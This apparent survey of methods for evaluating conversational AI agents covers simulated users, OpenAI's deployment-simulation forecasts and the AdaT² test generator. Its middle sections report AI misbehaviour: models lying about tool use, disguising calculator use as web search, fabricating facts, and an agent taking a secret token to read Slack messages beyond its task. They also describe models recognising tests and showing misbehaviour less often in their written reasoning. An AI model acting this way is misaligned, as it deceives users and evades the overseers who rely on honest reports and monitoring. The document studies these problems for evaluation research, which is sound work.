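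A test with a fixed history doesn't show how the agent's own earlier replies would affect its later ones. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) attributes roughly 70% to 90% of the wrong final answers in multi-turn conversations to the model's earlier replies. GPT-4o assigned the causes, so these figures depend on its judgement. A tester can put a wrong reply into the history and see whether the agent corrects it, but this doesn't show how often the agent would make such a mistake itself.

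A history of correct replies may help the agent. Alkhouli and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B seemed to do better in longer conversations, and suspected it was learning from the correct calls in the history.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark from Tencent and Peking University, directly measured how the conversation history affects scores. It tested 17 model configurations with three kinds of history: one with the model's own earlier replies, one with replies by GPT-5.5, and one with the user's messages but no real replies. The scores are the average percentage of the weighted requirements that the final answer met.

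| Task | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | No replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember a casual early remark | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Use the latest of several revised values | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Hold back an action until its conditions are met | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

In the first task, a user might mention a cat early on and ask for flower recommendations more than forty turns later. GPT-5.5's replies apparently helped by turning such remarks into explicit conditions. In the second task, removing the models' own replies helped almost as much as replacing them with good ones, so the problem seems to have been the outdated values in the models' own summaries. On both tasks, a fixed history written by a strong model makes the tested models look more capable than they are in their own conversations.

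The third task is the closest to a refund that the policy doesn't yet allow. Its average score hardly changed, but individual models' scores did. With GPT-5.5's replies, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 67.4 to 55.6 and Kimi K2.6 without extended reasoning rose from 52.2 to 60.2, which reversed their order. Ye and colleagues ran this experiment only once, so some of these shifts may be noise.

*TurnWise* (2026), another multi-turn benchmark, found that having a weaker model write the earlier replies changed absolute scores but typically didn't change the ranking of the models. This is reassuring for someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one, but less so for someone comparing two versions of the same agent, which probably score close together.

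### Fixed histories compared with live users

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a live simulated user with several shortcuts, and scores only the final response in each conversation. The user makes everyday requests to a general assistant, and the requirements change or accumulate as the conversation goes on. In one scenario, a beginner's inventory spreadsheet grows into a company-wide system that the user wants within a couple of months.

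On the same 200 cases, models passed 32.5% with a fixed history, 35.0% with replayed user messages, and 36.5% with the live simulated user. With a scripted user who disclosed each fact from a template, they passed 43.5%. The fixed-history and live results differ by only eight cases, which could be chance.

The effect on individual verdicts is larger than the effect on the averages. Chen and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed with the live user, then gave one model the other's complete history and scored its final response. This turned 62.5% of failures into passes and 60.4% of passes into failures. When they supplied only the user's messages from the other model's conversation, the figures were 45.8% and 54.2%. In control runs that used a model's own earlier conversation, the verdict changed in 0.0% of cases with the full history and 3.6% with only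 the user's messages.

The researchers interpret this as the history pulling a model towards the verdict of whichever model produced it. Their design can't quite show that, because the two models in each pair had opposite verdicts, so any change counts as a move towards the other model. A further control, using a history from a third model with the same verdict as the tested model, would help to show whether the other model's verdict matters or whether any other model's history has this effect. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, given the runs with a model's own history. The effect matters for recorded conversations because a new agent is always tested on a history that an older one helped to write.

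In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to predict the results of A/B experiments, in which randomly chosen users get a new version of an assistant while others keep the old one. A language model searched recorded conversations for the turn where the next reply mattered most. The researchers cut each conversation there, discarded the recorded reply, and had each version of the assistant write a new one. A classifier then scored the new replies by how likely the user was to return within six hours.

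With 1,000 such conversations, predictions from the single reply reached an F1 score of 68.2%. (F1 combines the share of predicted effects that were real with the share of real effects that were predicted.) Continuing each conversation with a simulated user raised the score to 81.9% after three turns, but it fell to 76.2% after eight. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of six experiments. On a broader set of eleven, the gain from three turns was 6.6 points, ranging from −6.7 to 23.7, so it may not be real. Engagement is also a poor substitute for correctness because, as Li and colleagues point out, a user may return because the assistant didn't help the first time.

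Simulated users have their own problems. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that agents' success on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. In Chen and colleagues' more tightly controlled set-up, changing that model moved pass rates by at most 4 points. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones and found that simulated users tend not to reproduce the communication friction that real people cause. An agent that copes well with simulated users may therefore do worse with customers.

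Some tools combine recordings with simulation. ElevenLabs can start a simulated conversation from a partial history, so a tester can begin just after a mistake and watch how the agent recovers over several turns. Databricks' *Conversation simulation* documents an experimental feature that extracts the user's goal and persona from a recorded session and gives them to a simulated user, which starts a new conversation. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a similar research set-up that also keeps the user's original opening message and files.

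In a new conversation, the old agent's replies can't serve as labels because the new agent may never reach the same point, so the tester needs criteria for the whole conversation. OpenAI also uses no reference reply when it replays production traffic.

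## OpenAI's deployment simulation: real conversations without a reference reply

Before OpenAI releases a model, it wants to know how often the model will misbehave with ordinary users, for instance by claiming to have finished a task that it hasn't finished. In June 2026 the company published a way of forecasting this, called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

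1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an older model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count the replies that a grader flags. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
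5. After the release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

Deployment simulation cuts conversations at the same point as N-1 testing but doesn't use the recorded reply. Suppose the shop from the refund example sampled 10,000 customer messages and had its new agent answer each one. If the old agent had once offered a refund after eight days, that mistake couldn't be used as a label. The shop would instead count how many new replies offer a refund too early. Someone would still have to write the ten-day rule into the grading prompt.

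The simulation stops after one reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns.

### The grader's errors

The grader is GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. It labels only the last reply in each conversation. For misbehaviour such as deception, it also reads the tested model's written reasoning, or chain of thought.

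About the grader's accuracy, Williams and colleagues state only that they reused graders OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. They give no figures for agreement with human reviewers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviours, and the grader for fabricated facts is known to have lower precision.

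Rare behaviours are hard to measure because the grader can wrongly flag some of the many normal replies. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 contain misbehaviour, and the grader finds all ten but also flags one normal reply in 10,000. It will flag about 20 replies, half of them false alarms. If the next model misbehaves twice as often, the number of flagged replies will rise from about 20 to 30, an increase of only 50%.

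The comparison after release wouldn't reveal this problem, because the same grader produces both numbers. If the production rate is 20, a forecast of 20 looks perfect even when half the flags are wrong. The comparison checks whether the simulation resembles production, not whether the flagged replies are bad.

### Testing the forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They left out business customers and conversations with file attachments, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

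OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern unsafe content and conversations, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly concern deception and poor conduct, such as inventing the output of a tool. One of the nine is calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which are the main ones, on 20 April. This was after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the results, the team corrected two mistakes in the figures for the baselines.

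There were two baselines. One assumes that each rate stays as it was with the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and covers nine of the categories. The table shows in how many categories the simulation scored better, and the p-value for its average advantage. (A p-value is the probability of an advantage at least this large if the simulation were really no better.)

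| GPT-5.4 forecasts | Against unchanged rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, improved simulation | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

No version of the simulation significantly beat the assumption that nothing changes. The later versions did beat the Challenging Prompts, but the forecasts made before the release did not beat them significantly. Williams and colleagues don't treat the final p-value as confirmatory, since they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

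The Challenging Prompts baseline was also at a disadvantage here because the researchers had to convert its scores on difficult prompts into production rates. For each category, they did this by fitting a two-parameter line to data from only three earlier models.

### Did the simulation predict the changes?

In the main result, the simulation correctly predicted whether the production rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts. These are the cases where the Challenging Prompts apply and the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They come from three launches, not just GPT-5.4.

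Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the baseline predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7, according to the paper's table. When small changes are also included, the scores are 20 and 16 out of 27. The simulation is ahead in each comparison, but a few cases account for much of its lead.

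Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are far more common than others. A forecast can get a high correlation just by treating fabricated facts as common and extremism as rare. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the printed rates give a correlation of about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives about 0.87. (These two figures are not in the paper.)

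The typical errors are also similar in size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, reports a median error of 1.5×, so a true rate of 10 might be estimated as 15 or 6.7. Keeping GPT-5.2's rates also gives a median error of about 1.5×, by the same calculation from the paper's table.

Individual categories vary much more. The rates below are flagged replies per 100,000.

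| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Calculator hacking also tripled, but the simulation had predicted that it would nearly disappear, and its forecast was 21 times too low.

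Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes the old rates hard to beat as forecasts. The simulation came closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This is a reasonable defence, because developers most need to know about large changes. But the old rate is necessarily a bad forecast for categories that changed a lot, and nobody can pick out those categories before the release.

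### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one (prefix error), or because the simulated setting differs from the real one (environment error).

To separate them, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on prefixes from its own conversations. This gives three rates for each behaviour:

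- A, the forecast: GPT-5.4 in the simulation, with prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations.
- B: GPT-5.4 in the simulation, with prefixes from its own conversations.
- C: GPT-5.4 in production.

A and B differ only in their prefixes, and B and C differ only in the environment. Therefore

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

The two errors multiply, so they can also cancel. If the old prefixes double a rate and the simulated environment halves it, the forecast is right by luck.

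The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5×, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight (21/2.5) in the error for calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the pipeline the simulation used to generate replies and the one ChatGPT uses, which they have since fixed. Simulating tools is a more lasting problem, because a web search may return different results today than it did last month. Calculator hacking depends on the browser tool, so simulating tools poorly could plausibly distort it, though the paper doesn't trace the error to a specific fault.

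For OpenAI, this is fairly good news, since engineers can improve a simulation but can't collect future conversations. However, the comparison covers only one launch, of a model similar to its predecessor. A new product feature could change people's requests much more. The median category also varied more from week to week within a single deployment than between neighbouring deployments, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that. The researchers now think using only the most recent conversations would probably have been better.

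For GPT-5.6 Sol, released as a preview in June 2026, OpenAI compared two simulations with each other instead of comparing one with production. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 continued conversations from GPT-5.5's deployment, so errors that affect both models equally cancel out. OpenAI also compared the GPT-5.5 simulation with GPT-5.5's real traffic and found a median environment error of 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise.

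OpenAI skipped the fifth step for GPT-5.5 and did not check its earlier forecasts, because it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison.

### Simulating the tools

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Letting an unreleased model make them on live systems during a test would be dangerous, because it might delete real data.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools by reading each tool call and writing a result. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 continued it from the prefix, and a separate GPT-5.4 imitated the tools with four aids:

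- the record of the original run, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and results from other conversations
- read-only access to network services.

A judge then saw the shared prefix with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

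This figure depends on the judge. Over eight rounds, the researchers had alternately improved the prompts for the judge and the tool simulator, both of which ran on GPT-5.4. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated continuation won 42% of the time when the tested model was GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% when it was its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The tested models had changed too, so the simulation hasn't necessarily become worse, but a newer judge can evidently distinguish simulated from real continuations some of the time.

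The recorded conversation still affects the test through its tool results, even though its final reply is gone. The simulator can reuse the recorded result, which shows a lamp, if the shop's new agent looks up order 4417 again. But if the agent first checks whether the customer has had earlier refunds, the simulator may have to make up the answer, and the agent's next decision then depends on an invented fact.

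Two results suggest that the simulated tools are good enough to be useful. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own Codex tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the original tasks. OpenAI also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5, and saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. Misbehaviour counts as serious if a reasonable user wouldn't expect the action and would strongly object to it, as with deleting cloud data without asking.

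OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison on 54,218 Codex tasks. The grader flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A grader can recognise this as a problem without knowing how to fix the notifications.

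Astra's lower count could partly reflect misbehaviour that the grader missed. The grader relies on the model's chain of thought, and according to the same system card, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour there.

### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with users. Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They had a separate copy of the model classify each conversation as real or a test. They also searched the chain of thought for remarks about being in an alignment test, and for reasoning about how the model would be graded or monitored.

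| | Real conversations | Deployment simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Remarks about an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The classifier seemed to identify conventional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A replayed conversation contains few such clues because a real person wrote the user's side.

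The later results for coding agents are less reassuring. On the Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Differences between models may explain some of this gap, since several different models produced the original traffic. For that reason, OpenAI considers the 42.6% result from the realism test more informative. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Awareness expressed in the reasoning is therefore less likely to explain Astra's better result, but a model can also notice a test without writing it down.

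### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates were off from production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Simulations with WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

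Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. They call the predictions surprisingly accurate, which is fair given that the conversations were two or three years old. But no category changed by more than a factor of six between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so an error of 11× could easily hide a change between two releases.

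Calculator hacking appeared at a similar rate on WildChat conversations as in GPT-5.1's real deployment, even though those conversations predate the behaviour. A prefix can therefore bring out a failure that never occurred in the original conversation.

Most outsiders also can't read a model's chain of thought. Sheahan and Carroll found that without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

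WildChat works less well for behaviour typical of agents, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six such categories than for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6×, because these six are most of the eight misalignment categories and an error factor can't be less than 1. They presumably calculated the two averages differently. Forecasts for the six categories are also worse on another measure, which accounts for the small numbers of cases. That is plausible, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

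### Common failures and rare ones

A random sample of prefixes measures how often users would encounter a failure, which a targeted test can't do. OpenAI selected the Challenging Prompts because earlier models had failed them. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 21% of those on harassment, but the grader flagged only 0.06% of the model's production replies for harassment.

A random sample can also contain failures that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have detected it before the release, though this is only one example, found in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times.

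Random sampling tends to miss rare failures. A behaviour must occur at a rate of about 3/N to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in N sampled replies. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI puts the limit in its own experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

With 2,000 recorded conversations, a smaller company like the shop could expect to see only failures more common than about one in 670. If its agent paid out an unauthorised refund once in 5,000 conversations, the sample would probably miss it. A targeted test could set up that situation and find the fault in a few runs, but it wouldn't show how often customers create the situation. As a compromise for future work, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimated failure rate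 for the oversampling.

Ordinary and targeted conversations can still rank models in nearly the same order. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and a GPT-5.4 judge checked the replies for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misalignment. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the WildChat ranking, but both judges are OpenAI models and could share a preference for the company's models.

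Sheahan and Carroll see two possible explanations. A model's everyday replies may reveal something about how it behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as hallucination and poor handling of uncertainty. In that case, a good average on targeted tests could hide the rare failures the tests were designed to find.

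## AdaT²: rules extracted from an agent's replies

OpenAI can write grading prompts because it knows how its models should behave, but a tester who can only chat with an agent has to work out the agent's policy. AdaT² (Adaptive Test Transformations), which Lin and colleagues published in October 2026, extracts the policy from what the agent says, such as its reasons for refusing a request.

The group developed AdaT² because of problems with AgentEval, its earlier tool for writing tests from exploratory conversations. AgentEval sorts the agent's replies into activities, such as processing an exchange, and prompts a language model to write tests for each activity. One activity can involve several rules, so the model has to guess which one to test and what the agent should do. The behaviour it chose was often a general habit of good service, such as asking for a missing value, that the agent's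 policy doesn't mention. AdaT² instead gives the model one rule at a time, together with the expected behaviour.

### From a reply to a statement

AdaT² starts with exploratory conversations in which GPT-6 Luna plays the user (24 per agent in the experiments). The same model then reads the conversations one at a time and records each general rule the agent stated. Lin and colleagues call such a rule a statement, and AdaT² stores it with the reply it came from.

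In one conversation, the airline agent explained that a customer can change the cabin class of a reservation, but only for all its flights together. The extractor turned this into the statement that if a reservation has more than one flight, all of them must have the same cabin class.

GPT-6 Luna then runs a grounding check, comparing each statement with the stored reply and removing those that the reply doesn't support. It also ranks the remaining statements by how confident it is that an agent must behave as each one describes.

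Statements leave out incidental values, so they would not include the retail agent's wrong price difference of $7.01, which could enter AgentEval's criteria. A statement would still include a wrong time limit, because the limit is the condition.

### Plain and transformed tests

For a plain test, the generator receives a statement and its reply and writes a test of the case the statement describes. In the cabin-class example, the user first asks the agent to look up reservation NO6JO3, which has two business-class flights she hasn't taken yet. She then asks whether she may move the first flight to economy and keep the second in business. The agent passes if it says this isn't allowed and fails if it says it is. The test checks only the agent's answer, so it doesn't show what the agent would do if a user told it to make the change.

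An agent that refused every cabin change would also pass. To get tests of other cases, AdaT² has a catalogue of 91 instructions, the same for every agent. Each instruction changes one thing about a test, such as a value, the wording of the request or the state of the conversation. The generator combines a statement with an instruction and writes a transformed test, or reports that the two don't fit together:

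| Statement | Instruction | Transformed test |
|---|---|---|
| All flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class | Make two related inputs equal | The user asks to move both flights to economy; the agent should allow it |
| All flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class | Set a numeric input to zero | None, because the request contains no number |
| If a cabin change lowers the price, the customer gets the difference back | Approve only part of a proposed change | The user proposes moving both flights to economy but approves only the first; the agent should refuse the partial change |
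| A user who gives two of four personal details may raise her card's daily cash limit | Omit one required input | The user gives only her date of birth; the agent should not raise the limit yet |

The refund example comes from an actual run. The agent explained the refund and cabin-class rules in the same reply, so the example's test checks the cabin-class rule even though that rule isn't in the refund statement.

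A transformed test needs a new label, because the statement applies only to requests that meet its condition. AdaT² prompts the generator to find a reply in the exploratory conversations that states what should happen in the changed case. The original reply happened to cover the request to move both flights. AdaT² doesn't check these labels.

### Choosing which pairs to try

The 126 statements and 91 instructions form 11,466 possible pairs, but a run may try at most 400. For each attempt, a program chooses a statement and then an instruction.

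It prefers statements that differ from those it has already used. A language model often extracts the same rule twice in slightly different words, and testing both versions would be wasteful. The program represents each statement h as a list of numbers eₕ, so that similar texts have similar numbers, and calculates its novelty as

v(h) = 1 − max cos(eₕ, eₕ′),

where h′ ranges over the statements that already have a transformed test. The cosine is close to 1 for two texts that say nearly the same thing, so a near-duplicate of a used statement has a novelty close to 0.

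For each instruction k, the program estimates two quantities from earlier attempts. One is θₖ, the probability that the instruction fits a statement. The other is μₖ, the average reward of the resulting tests, where a pass earns 1, an inconclusive verdict 0.5 and a fail 0. On attempt i, the program picks the instruction with the highest score

f(k) = qᵢ(θₖ) · qᵢ(μₖ) · γ^mₖ.

Here qᵢ is an upper quantile, an optimistic estimate that the true value exceeds with probability 1/(i + 1), given the results so far. The value of an instruction with few attempts is uncertain, so its estimate is higher and it is more likely to be chosen. The last factor penalizes reuse. In it, mₖ is the number of earlier attempts with the instruction and γ is 0.5, so each attempt halves the score.

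Suppose the program knows nothing about the instructions at the start. On the ninth attempt, it uses the 90% quantiles, and the scores are as follows (a calculation from the formula, not an example in the paper):

| Instruction's record | Score |
|---|---|
| Never used | 0.81 |
| Used once, test passed | 0.45 |
| Used once, test failed | 0.32 |
| Used once, didn't fit the statement | 0.31 |

AdaT² starts with estimates that favour instructions likely to fit, and these seem to be the main reason it needs fewer attempts than random selection. To write 50 transformed tests, it needed about 52 attempts for the airline agent and 53 for the retail agent, compared with about 75 and 71 when a program picked pairs at random. A version that kept the starting estimates without learning from results needed about 55 and 52. The tests from random selection were valid nearly as often as those from AdaT².

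The reported choices are hard to reconcile with the formula. On average, about a third of the attempts in a run (roughly 17 of 52) used the same instruction. By the 17th use, the penalty alone would have cut that instruction's score to at most 0.5¹⁶, or 0.000015, while more than half the catalogue was still unused. Perhaps the count restarts during a run, or the starting estimates practically rule out most of the catalogue.

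### Why passing tests earn a reward

Instructions are rewarded when the agent passes their tests, even though testers usually want tests that find faults, because the tester can't tell what caused a failure. The agent may be wrong, the test may have a wrong label, or the judge may have made a mistake. If the agent is mostly right, a pass suggests that the test is sound, and Lin and colleagues found that passed tests were valid more often than the others.

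The drawback is that an instruction that exposes a real fault gets a reward of 0, just like one that produces a nonsensical test, and the program becomes less likely to choose it again. Conversely, if the agent has misstated a rule and repeats the mistake, a test with the wrong label passes and earns the full reward.

AdaT² keeps the tests that fail, unlike the ordinary software test generators that Charoosaei and colleagues describe. The developer can still read each failure, even if the search has since moved away from that kind of test.

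Lin and colleagues note that 10 of the 12 faults an expert confirmed came from transformed tests. This offers little reassurance because it compares them with plain tests, which involve no instructions. Random pairs are a better comparison because they are chosen without regard to verdicts. With random pairs, too, fewer than one valid test per run of 50 received a fail verdict on average. That is too few failures to show whether the reward makes AdaT² miss faults.

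### Valid tests and where their labels come from

The experiments used the airline, retail, telecom and banking agents from τ³-bench, all running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-6 Luna wrote the tests and judged the runs, so the same misinterpretation could affect both. The auditor, a different model (GPT-6.1 Sol), labelled the tests without being told which method had produced them.

A test counts as valid if it meets three requirements and covers at least one boundary:

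- The facts it assumes are true in the agent's database.
- Its messages lead to the situation it checks.
- Every behaviour it expects follows from the agent's documents (its prompt, tool code and knowledge base) or necessarily from general knowledge.

A test is explicitly valid if every expected behaviour follows from the documents. An airline agent should refuse to book a flight for a past date even if its policy never mentions past dates, so a test of this could be valid without being explicitly valid.

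Lin and colleagues compared AdaT² with AgentEval and with direct prompting, in which the generator reads the same conversations and writes tests without using any statements. In the table, "Boundaries" counts only boundaries that the agent's documents define. "Inconclusive" is the share of runs of valid tests that didn't show whether the agent behaved correctly.

| Agent | Method | Tests | Valid | Explicitly valid | Boundaries | Inconclusive |
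|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | AdaT² | 300 | 88.3% | 83.3% | 75 | 8.7% |
| | AgentEval | 90 | 82.2% | 55.6% | 71 | 6.8% |
| | Direct | 126 | 72.2% | 59.5% | 67 | 11.0% |
| Banking | AdaT² | 300 | 84.7% | 81.7% | 147 | 17.8% |
| | AgentEval | 91 | 90.1% | 68.1% | 82 | 8.5% |
| | Direct | 104 | 84.6% | 78.8% | 84 | 4.5% |
| Retail | AdaT² | 276 | 84.1% | 77.2% | 71 | 20.7% |
| | AgentEval | 83 | 90.4% | 66.3% | 70 | 4.0% |
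| | Direct | 83 | 84.3% | 71.1% | 60 | 11.4% |
| Telecom | AdaT² | 300 | 74.3% | 62.7% | 77 | 21.9% |
| | AgentEval | 86 | 83.7% | 47.7% | 64 | 15.3% |
| | Direct | 96 | 77.1% | 52.1% | 49 | 18.9% |

AdaT²'s clearest advantage is in explicit validity. AgentEval's tests were valid more often overall for three of the four agents, but 22% to 36% of them relied on general knowledge for some expected behaviour, compared with 3% to 12% of AdaT²'s. Such tests can still be useful, since most companies would want an agent to ask for a missing order number. But a failure is harder to act on when no document requires the behaviour, and half of AgentEval's eight false alarms came from these tests.

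Statements seem to give the labels better support without making the tests more varied. Plain tests were explicitly valid more often than direct tests, but for equal numbers of tests, the direct tests covered at least as many boundaries (49 to 84, compared with 38 to 73). Statements also help to produce more tests, because direct prompting stopped by itself after 83 to 126 tests, when the generator found nothing more to test.

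Suite size also complicates the comparison with AgentEval, because AdaT² wrote more than three times as many tests. It still covered only four more boundaries for the airline agent and one more for the retail agent. Differences this small may not be meaningful, because the auditor grouped each method's boundaries separately. The difference was larger for the banking agent, where AdaT² covered 147 boundaries and AgentEval covered 82.

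The larger suites also found fewer real faults per test. The expert confirmed 12 faults from AdaT²'s 1,176 tests and six from AgentEval's 350, or about 1.0 and 1.7 per 100 tests. Nearly half of AdaT²'s tests are plain tests, but they account for only two of its 12 faults. This is unsurprising, since plain tests cover rules that the agent has already stated.

AdaT² had more inconclusive runs than AgentEval for every agent, mostly because the judge couldn't reach a verdict on plain tests. One possible reason is that some criteria apply only after certain replies. In the cabin-class test, both criteria apply only once the agent has reported two unflown business-class flights, so an agent that answers without mentioning them neither passes nor fails.

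Both methods also rarely test the two sides of the same boundary. AdaT² tested both sides of 13 of 75 boundaries for the airline agent and 11 of 147 for the banking agent. An agent that always refuses, or always agrees, could pass the tests for the rest.

### A re-implemented baseline

The AgentEval in this comparison is a re-implementation, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge may differ from the original. They removed the limit on the number of tests and used AdaT²'s runner and judge. Their version writes one test for each activity and each transition between activities, whereas they describe the original as targeting only the activities.

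The original also used a different generator, MiMo-v2.6-pro, and a different auditor, GLM-5.2. In that experiment, 89% to 98% of its boundary tests were valid, compared with 82% to 90% for the re-implementation. The definitions of validity also differ, so the lower percentages don't show that the re-implementation is worse. Because of these differences, the comparison is better evidence about two ways of guiding a generator than about AgentEval as its developers first built it.

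### Seeded faults

To check whether the tests catch faults, Lin and colleagues made eight faulty copies of the airline agent and eight of the retail agent. They rewrote one passage of the policy in each copy to require different behaviour. A suite detects the fault if one of its tests passes on the original agent and fails on the copy, and the auditor agrees that the fault caused the failure.

| Agent | AdaT² | AgentEval | Direct |
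|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Retail | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

AdaT² detected every fault that AgentEval detected, and five more. Suite size probably explains part of this. For the three airline faults that AgentEval missed, AgentEval had 0, 3 and 1 relevant tests, while AdaT² had 7, 13 and 13. The paper doesn't report how much of the lead would remain if AdaT²'s suites were cut to the size of AgentEval's. The comparison also used only one suite per method and agent.

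All three methods missed the same four retail faults. These concern identifying a customer by a stated user ID, transferring a customer to a human, the accepted reasons for cancelling an order, and exchanging an item only for another version of the same product. Several of these are routine in a shop, and a developer couldn't rely on the suite to detect such faults in a new version of the agent.

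The original AgentEval did much better on its own seeded faults. On average, it detected 28 of 32 changes to policy rules across the four agents, including 7.8 of 8 in retail. But Lin and colleagues chose those rules because AgentEval already had valid tests that involved them. For AdaT², they defined the faults before running any test on the faulty agents, which gives a better idea of how well a suite detects faults it wasn't prepared for.

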